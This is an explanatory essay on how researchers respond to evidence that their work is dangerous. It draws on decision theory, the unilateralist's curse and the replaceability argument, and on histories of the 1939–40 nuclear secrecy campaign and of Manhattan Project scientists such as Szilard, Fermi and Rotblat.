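# How researchers who build dangerous capabilities respond to later evidence of their risks

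## The choices open to a researcher, and how uncertainty bears on them

Scientists and engineers sometimes learn, during a project or years later, that their work could do grave harm. Physicists faced this with the nuclear chain reaction in 1939, molecular biologists with gene splicing in the 1970s, and virologists with altered bird flu in 2011. People who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems face it now. Some researchers carried on unchanged, some resigned in public, and most did something in between. They seldom had conclusive evidence when changing course would have been easiest, so any judgement of their conduct depends on what a reasonable person should do with weak evidence of a very large harm.

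A dangerous capability is a technical ability, such as a weapon, an organism or a skill of an AI system, that could cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both benefit and harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group that accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. The strain is a dangerous capability, and the knowledge of how it arose is dual-use because it could help people make a weapon or prepare a defence.

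### The possible responses

A researcher who comes to suspect such a danger can do roughly seven things, and many people have tried several of them in turn.

- Continue. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and at CERN, near Geneva, went ahead with collisions of heavy nuclei after experts had reviewed a suggestion that these might destroy the Earth, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review.
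- Add safeguards. Biologists who spliced DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, resumed their work in the 1970s under tighter laboratory rules.
- Withhold publication. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that splitting uranium could lead to an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody.
- Agree a moratorium, which is a temporary halt to a defined kind of work. American microbiologists did so for recombinant DNA in mid-1974, until a conference could discuss its safety.
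- Redirect the work. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the methods behind modern AI, set up the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, as he recounts in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).
- Leave. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explained his move from a leading AI company to an independent evaluator, METR.
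- Campaign for outside control. In October 2026 Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, as Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reported.

A researcher can resign or withhold a result alone, but a moratorium needs every capable group to join and can fail if one refuses. Some responses are also easier to reverse than others. A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, but no one can take it back after that.

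### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in 1980 that society tends to learn about a technology's harms only as it loses control of the technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they cannot tell which changes it needs, because most of its effects appear only after many people have begun to use it. By the time the harms are plain, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and the people who depend on it resist any change. The motor car was one of his examples. In 1908 its makers could have altered its design with little trouble, but nobody could have predicted what its exhaust would do to the air in large cities. When scientists traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, millions of people relied on driving.

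The record of the last half-century contradicts the strict form of the dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* holds that knowledge of these risks and control over them vary independently from case to case. When a new machine does harm through a well-understood mechanism, such as smoke from burning fuel, regulators can foresee the harm. Trouble is more likely when the mechanism is new, as it was when chemists discovered in the 1970s that refrigerant gases destroy the ozone layer.

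Risks that arise inside research are the least understood, but people have unusually strong control over them. An experiment may disturb a natural process that nobody has disturbed before. In the collider case and two biological ones, experts disagreed about whether the danger deserved attention, and comparison with better-known processes gave only a very loose upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. But a public funder can attach conditions to a grant or withdraw the money, and the specialists are few enough to know one another and debate the risks. The colliders ran without catastrophe, but the article counts this as a success only with reservations, because the reviews may have been either sound risk assessment or a formality before a gamble that happened to succeed.

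An individual researcher's decision has the most influence while the work is confined to a few laboratories, but that is also when the researcher knows least about what the work will lead to.

### The value of waiting

A researcher who is unsure of the risks can wait and learn more. Economists can estimate the value of waiting, which they call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the forest is not. Clearing the forest now is irreversible, while keeping it for a few years leaves both choices open and may reveal what it is worth. Waiting has this extra value only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and the delay brings information.

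Suppose, as an invented example, that a research step brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 5%. Going ahead now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. Suppose also that a decisive test exists, but the delay it requires reduces the gain by a tenth. The researcher who waits for the test proceeds if the step is safe, gaining 9, and otherwise stops and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on average, nearly twice as much as going ahead now.

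With these figures, waiting remains the better choice unless the delay removes more than about half of the gain. Even if the test caught only a fifth of harmful cases, waiting would be worth 4.55, slightly more than going ahead at once, provided the test never raised a false alarm. If the test caught none, waiting would be worth 3.55, less than going ahead at once.

A rival can reverse the result. Let q be the probability that somebody else takes the same step while the researcher waits, and assume for the moment that going first would prevent this. The result then depends largely on whose gains the researcher counts.

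| Gains counted (all harm counted in each row) | Rival's chance of harm | Worth of waiting | Going now (worth 4.5) is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 5% | 8.55 − 13.55q | q is above about 0.30 |
| Everyone's | 5% | 8.55 − 4.05q | never |
| Everyone's | 10% | 8.55 − 9.55q | q is above about 0.42 |

In the top row, a rival who moves first takes the whole gain and leaves the researcher with only a share in the danger, an expected loss of 5. A 30% chance of that is enough to make hurrying look sensible. In the middle row, the researcher does not mind who gets the benefit. At worst, waiting then leads to the same gamble as going now, worth 4.5, so waiting is never worse. Researchers in a race may believe they are hurrying for the sake of the world when the calculation that supports hurrying is the one in the top row, where a rival's gain is worth nothing to them.

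The bottom row is the respectable case for haste. A rival with a 10% chance of causing harm turns the step into a bad bet, worth −1, and a careful researcher who expects such a rival has reason to get there first once q passes 0.42. But this holds only if going first really stops the rival. If the rival presses on regardless, its 10% risk is there whichever choice the careful researcher makes, and it gives no reason to hurry. (A wartime enemy needs separate treatment, since what it counts as a gain may be the harm that everyone else fears.)

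This arithmetic rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that researchers learn something by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, the economists who introduced the concept, had in mind information that arrives over time whether or not anyone goes ahead. In a laboratory, running the experiment is often the only way to learn whether it is dangerous. In those cases, pausing alone does little good, and the more useful precaution is to run a smaller or better-contained version of the experiment.

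The calculation also assumes a 5% chance of harm. Going ahead now stops being worthwhile once that chance passes one in eleven, about 9%. Two competent people who estimated it at 5% and 10% would reach opposite decisions, and early in a new field they may have no measurement that could show which estimate is right.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each take the step alone, disagreement of this kind makes a harmful step more likely, an effect Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the step is harmful on balance, and several well-meaning laboratories each estimate its value and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Their errors are random, so some underestimate the value and others overestimate it. The underestimates change nothing, since those laboratories would have been right to hold back anyway, but a single large enough overestimate leads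 a laboratory to take the step. The laboratory that most underestimates the risk is therefore likely to decide the outcome for everyone.

Suppose that none of N laboratories is selfish or biased, but each independently has a probability p of misjudging a harmful step as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. With ten laboratories and p at 10%, that is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To bring the joint risk down to 10%, each laboratory would have to cut its error rate to about 1%.

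The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Ten laboratories that read the same papers and share a blind spot will tend to be right or wrong together, and if their errors are perfectly correlated, the figure falls back to 10%. In real scientific fields, errors are probably partly correlated.

Bostrom and colleagues give a real example from the late 1970s. Four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

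The three philosophers first consider talking, since sharing data may resolve the disagreement. Often it doesn't, and sometimes the data themselves should stay private. A researcher can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone, by asking what the step is probably worth given that everyone else able to take it has declined. In the philosophers' model, where the typical error in an estimate is 1, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two decision-makers the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four it reaches 1. Finally, a researcher can keep their own opinion but defer in action to a law, a vote, or their best guess at how the groups able to take the step would vote, though this is hard for people who are sure they are right.

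A rule of deferring to the majority would also have required Daniel Ellsberg to keep quiet. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own argument. They answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well better than those that turned out badly, and that a vote of everyone affected might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, objects that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge the reverse problem, that when a project needs everybody's consent, the most pessimistic party can block something worthwhile. For researchers, the curse seems to matter most for acts that nobody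 can reverse, such as publishing a recipe, and much less for a warning that others can check and dismiss.

### The replaceability argument

The most common reason for carrying on also depends on the existence of other capable groups. According to the replaceability argument, one person's refusal changes nothing, because someone else will do the same work. In the illustration above, this is the case where q equals 1. Going ahead and waiting then have the same value, provided that everyone's gain is counted and the rival is no more dangerous than the researcher.

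*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) carefully defends the argument that a person's effect in a job depends on what their replacement would have done. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, makes a difference of one life. Similarly, an engineer who joins a petrochemical company adds to the world's emissions only what they produce beyond what the next applicant would have produced, which may be nothing. If the engineer then gives away much of the salary, even the people the company harms are better off than if the engineer had refused the job. MacAskill, a philosopher, extends the argument to some controversial careers but excludes those he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing. A safety-minded researcher can argue in the same way that the post will exist whether or not they take it, so it is better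 filled by someone who will report the problems.

The argument for working on dangerous research in order to make it safer is strong, but anyone who makes it should also count how much the researcher would speed the work up. A researcher good enough to make the work noticeably safer is probably good enough to make it noticeably faster.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later retreated from its early use of the argument. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) apologised for presenting too simple a picture, sometimes as a partial defence of harmful jobs. An employer who loses the best candidate may find nobody suitable or have to settle for someone much weaker. Taking a job has a smaller effect than it appears to, but no one knows how much smaller, and half of a great harm is still a great harm. There is also the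 moral objection that shooting a man is wrong even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway. One can add that a replacement takes time to find, and in the illustration a delay long enough to run the test was worth 4.05.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that someone else would do the work anyway in a 1975 essay, which also appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He imagines a scientist who agrees that the country would be better off without chemical weapons research but takes a job in it because someone else would. Glover finds this hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results, and he looks for an answer in side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the other applicant might never have done. Refusing on principle may also shift colleagues' opinions a little, and it leaves the scientist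 free to oppose the research without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job while privately disapproving, and perhaps works as slowly as they dare, lives in constant bad faith, which may spread to the rest of their life. Small acts can also encourage others to do the same, as when each vote for a minor party makes the next voter think it has a chance. Refusals might build up in the same way in a field of a few dozen specialists.

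Glover admits that this is not always enough. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no hope of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. If only consequences matter, this scientist may be right to accept the work. Many people would still say that one should take no part in an evil, even if others do, an attitude that Glover draws from a speech by Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Glover admires people who live by this rule but doubts the rule itself, because other people may be harmed when someone refuses to take part.

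All of this depends on whether someone else really would do the work as soon and as well. *"But it will happen anyway"* (2009), a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, makes the same point about the broader idea that technology advances whatever moralists think. This is an empirical claim that needs evidence, and the person making it often has the most to gain if it is true.

### Motivated reasoning and honest disagreement

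Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A researcher can do this without lying, for example by checking an unwelcome study twice and a welcome one once. Bengio says he fell into it over the risks of his own work. In the illustration, shading an estimate from 10% down to 5% is enough to make a step that isn't worth taking look worthwhile.

Whole institutions can also interpret uncertainty in the way that suits them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an argument about fisheries by the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. Nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be taken from a sea, and those who profit from fishing push for the more optimistic estimates, so too many fish are caught even where laws limit the catch. When scientists first describe a new way in which an established product does harm, sincere doubt about the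 finding is normal, but people who sell the product express doubt at the same time and in the same terms. An outsider who hears two scientists ask for more data cannot easily tell which of them would accept it.

When a researcher's opinion matches their interest, that is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. People who thought a line of research too dangerous mostly never entered it, or they left. Bostrom and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask who should vote on a risky project, since the people able to carry it out are disproportionately those who always thought it a good idea. A laboratory can therefore fill up with optimists even if none of them has distorted the evidence. Someone who has resigned over a danger, or built a reputation on warning of it, also has a conclusion they would rather not give up.

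Researchers' conduct over time is better evidence of whether their disagreement about the risks is honest. Others can check whether a researcher stops after a result they had said in advance would make them stop, and whether their estimate of the risk changes when unwelcome results come in. If a researcher demands stronger proof each time the evidence comes close to meeting their standard, honest disagreement becomes the less likely explanation.

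## Physicists who tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, spent the spring of 1939 asking his colleagues to stop publishing on uranium. He feared that German scientists would use the results to build a bomb. Most agreed, some against their own judgement, but physicists at a laboratory in Paris refused and the plan collapsed in April. A year later, American physicists accepted much the same plan.

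### Why the number of neutrons mattered

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, the process can sustain itself as a chain reaction. The number of new fissions each fission causes equals the number of neutrons it releases times the fraction of them that split another nucleus. The rest escape or are absorbed by other atoms. If the result is below one, the chain dies out. If it is two, the number of fissions doubles each round, and eighty rounds can split about a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second.

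Whether a bomb was possible depended first on how many neutrons each fission released, which nobody had measured when news of fission reached America in January 1939. If the number was one or fewer, no arrangement of uranium could explode. At two, more than half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission for the reaction to grow, and at 3.5, only about 29% would. The modern figure is about 2.5, which puts the threshold at about 40%.

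### Szilard's patent and the argument at Columbia

Szilard had thought of a chain reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented the idea in 1934. Patents are normally public, so he then assigned his to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret. In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, disliked secrecy on principle and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. The mechanisms he was then considering could not, in fact, have worked. By December 1938 Szilard had also given up on the idea, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled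 the withdrawal by telegram.

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy at once, before anyone had detected neutrons coming out of a splitting nucleus. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Isidor Rabi passed the suggestion on to Enrico Fermi, a colleague who had recently left Fascist Italy for Columbia University in New York, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that both he and Fermi wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi's way was to play down an unlikely idea, while his own was to take precautions as if it were true.

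Fermi's view was the usual one. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that physicists expected the next generation to build it, if anyone did. They had some grounds for this, since the bomb they could picture was many tons of natural uranium, which would not have exploded. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily.

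On 2 February Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group in the field. He described the letter as a precaution, said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publications, and promised a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. Joliot's group waited some weeks for the cable, concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and went on with their experiments.

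Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which supplied slow neutrons when placed inside a block of beryllium. On 3 March, he and Walter Zinn aimed these neutrons at uranium and looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from fission. They found them in an afternoon and described the result in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939). Fermi and Herbert Anderson confirmed it with a different apparatus. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

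They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi believed open publication was part of scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He arranged for the journal to delay printing the papers.

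### The French refusal

Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had by then reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the French would eventually have to join in the secrecy, since otherwise the Americans would see French results without sharing their own. He and Fermi left the decision to George Pegram, the head of their department.

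While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends put together a workable plan. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, cabled it to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would circulate the manuscripts among themselves. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support, as did a group working on fission in Washington. The editor of the *Physical Review* knew of the plan. Niels Bohr, the most respected nuclear theorist of the time, doubted that a bomb was possible and that secrecy could last, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to comply.

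Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because they had learned that an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. That report, however, concerned a few stray neutrons that appear some seconds after fission and cannot sustain an explosive chain. In a later release, the same service had confused them with the neutrons that might sustain one. Szilard cabled an explanation, and the group replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

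The French had better reasons to publish than the news report. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. He also expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and his group needed to be first with its discoveries to raise money for developing nuclear power. As far as they could tell, the pact was the work of two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia department, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep to it. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have had more influence. On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Any one of them could defeat the plan by publishing, and this is the kind of situation in which the unilateralist's curse arises.

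Pegram gave up too, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had visited Illinois and found a physicist there, Maurice Goldhaber, who knew the Columbia results, so Rabi assumed the news was already out. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. On 22 April *Nature* published a second French paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four.

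### What the second paper set off

The French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission was too high and the Columbia estimate of two was too low, but the French one had more effect because it made a chain reaction look easily achievable. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. Weart credits the French paper with starting official research in both countries. He is less sure about its effect in the Soviet Union, where Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Academy of Sciences at about the same time.

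In May 1939, Adler and von Halban wrote in *Nature* that a self-perpetuating reaction now seemed possible and that a system rich in uranium might explode (*Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus*).

Weart judges that the secrecy plan nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. The French thought that scientists everywhere were racing to count the neutrons, but by his account only Columbia was attempting a similar experiment. Weart probably overstates how long secrecy could have lasted. Two young physicists in Leningrad, Georgy Flerov and Lev Rusinov, counted the neutrons that spring, and German physicists had discovered fission. A successful pact might have delayed the German and British programmes by some months, but it could not have stopped a competent laboratory from repeating an experiment that took Szilard an afternoon once he had the equipment.

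Szilard thought the most dangerous questions were still to come. He told Joliot in July that physicists might yet set up "a sort of second line of defense" by withholding later results.

### Why secrecy held in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. President Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee in response to a letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, but the committee did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

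Szilard had already begun with his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably run, and he asked the editor not to print it yet. He was also using the paper as a threat. By his own account, he and Einstein let the government know that it would appear unless officials asked him to withhold it and took some action on uranium. The strongest advocate of secrecy was so worried by American inaction that he was willing to put his own secret at risk. (By 1945 his worry was the bomb's use, and he petitioned against it.)

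That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether graphite could be used in a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. Szilard also persuaded Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, and in May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a much more important paper. Turner had worked out that a reactor would turn common uranium-238 into a new element that should undergo fission. That element, plutonium, offered an easier route to a bomb than separating uranium-235.

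The *Physical Review* still published one sensitive paper, a letter of 15 June 1940 in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported making neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium is the step before plutonium in Turner's scheme. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. It is hard to show that the letter did any harm. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German Army that July that a reactor could breed a new explosive element, but he may have reached the idea independently.

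The mistake helped settle the matter in America. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a small subcommittee on uranium publications under the National Academy of Sciences. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited group of researchers. He told authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled what American journals printed on fission, without any government official taking part.

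Breit offered authors much the same terms that Weisskopf had cabled to Paris. But Breit wrote as the chairman of an Academy committee, and he needed the consent of only a few editors, not of every laboratory. The strong groups in other countries had also stopped publishing, so an American who held back a result had less reason to fear that a rival would publish it first. The German army was also overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

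Removing a whole subject from the journals could also show an attentive reader that the subject was important. Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, was serving in the Soviet air force early in 1942 when he looked through foreign journals in a university library. He expected to find responses to his discovery, but he found nothing on fission, and the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His reasoning was sound, but it is uncertain how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on the bomb since the previous autumn.

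### Did silence about carbon mislead the Germans?

The boldest claim for the 1940 secrecy campaign is that it kept Germany from building a reactor. Weart writes that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a version of the claim while discussing whether governments should classify AI research.

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, was plentiful, while heavy water, which contains a rare heavier form of hydrogen, came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, a kind of target area for each nucleus. The value for carbon that Anderson and Fermi withheld was 3.0 millibarns.

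In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested a large sphere of the purest industrial graphite that the German firm Siemens made. They found that slow neutrons diffused a typical distance of 36 centimetres through it, less than the 61 that theory had predicted. Bothe and Jensen then burned a sample and tested the ash to see whether impurities were absorbing the neutrons. The ash explained only a small part of the absorption, so they attributed the rest to carbon itself and gave it a cross section of 7.5. A colleague, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a reactor could not work if carbon's cross section was above 7.8. The German project settled on heavy water but never obtained enough of it.

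*Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual account, that Bothe made an error, perhaps because his graphite contained boron. One boron atom per about 200,000 carbon atoms is enough to double the neutron absorption. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, blamed Bothe after the war and said that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the experiment.

Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) and came to a different conclusion. Air gaps made no noticeable difference. The graphite did contain boron, but it escaped as vapour when Bothe burned the sample, through a process nobody understood until the 1950s. Both sides also underestimated how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which raised their absorption figures by roughly a fifth.

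| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Anderson and Fermi, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Bothe was wrong about carbon but nearly right about the graphite he could get, which was almost exactly at Höcker's limit. Fermi's figure was nearly correct by luck. His graphite also contained boron, but flaws in his method probably hid its effect. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. He and Bothe both ran into the puzzle of the missing boron in January 1941. Szilard guessed that it had evaporated, but a physicist at National Carbon, which had analysed the graphite for him, told him that this was unlikely. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually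 pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could commandeer a company's furnaces to turn it into about 250 tons of graphite.

The Germans did not stay deceived for long either. Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. When the Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged that the true figure for carbon was probably lower than Bothe's, but held that nobody could make purer graphite in practice. By then coke was in desperately short supply, and the steel industry needed it. Park and colleagues therefore consider the choice of heavy water rational.

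Some evidence counts against them. In 1947 a former Siemens manager told Heisenberg that his factory could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time if anyone had asked. Park and colleagues suspect the manager meant a heat treatment that removes most impurities but leaves boron behind.

The withheld number was not new to the Germans. Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, and a German survey of neutron data mistakenly printed it in 1942 as Bothe's measurement. An American measurement published in 1940 would have carried more authority than a prediction and might have led Bothe to look for boron before he ruled carbon out, but Germany would still have lacked the coke. Secrecy also hurt Germany's enemies, since British and Soviet scientists, who did not have Fermi's figure, neglected graphite too. At most, the silence about carbon probably deprived the German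 project of a reason to look for cleaner graphite a year or so before the Army's review.

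## Manhattan Project scientists after the German threat faded, 1944 to 1946

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, who had resolved in 1939 to tell nobody that a bomb might be possible, changed his mind for this reason. He recalled convincing himself that only a threat to retaliate could stop Hitler from using such a weapon (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). He never imagined that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory in June 1945, also called the danger of a German bomb the main motive for the American effort.

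By the end of 1944, anyone who knew what Allied intelligence knew no longer had the German threat as a reason to work on the bomb. In November, an American mission had searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Most project scientists did not hear of this, and Franck and colleagues wrote that they had worried about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test of a bomb. Japan, the remaining enemy, did not provide the same reason. Byers (2002) points out in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that it was common knowledge that the Japanese lacked the resources to make one.

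The officials in charge had never tied the bomb so closely to Germany. In May 1943 their policy committee already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, discussed with the under-secretary of war whether anyone was hesitating to use the bomb. Groves said that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

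### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Rotblat came to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, early in 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay on leaving the project, describes a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. (Rotblat vouched for the meaning but not the exact words.) Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was helping to betray an ally. The work was also taking the Americans so long that the Germans seemed unlikely to finish first. He still stayed for some months because, as he explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up, he asked to leave.

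Security officers produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented. The chief of intelligence conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade him to discuss his real reason for leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

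Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others accepted that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives, and planned to campaign against any further use after the war. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. By Rotblat's account, these three groups together were a minority, and most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

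Rotblat wrote this comparison forty years later and had a stake in how it came out, but other evidence supports parts of it. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. The argument about saving lives was also serious. In June 1945 American soldiers were still fighting on Okinawa, and the invasion of Japan's main islands was due in November. An official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs or an invasion, but historians still dispute this, and nobody at Los Alamos could have known it. The plan to wait for the test was weaker, because the test came only three weeks before the destruction of Hiroshima, and by then the government had already decided to use the bomb.

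Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. A resignation can change colleagues' minds only if they know the reason for it, and he was not free to tell them. Holdren's obituary, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. That may be true, but the official explanation for Rotblat's exit was false, so the records might not reveal another case like his. His later influence was much greater. He moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He never claimed to be sure that he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

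### The atmospheric ignition calculation

Three years before the test, the project's scientists had examined one of its possible dangers. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but in a hot enough gas some collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the director of Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

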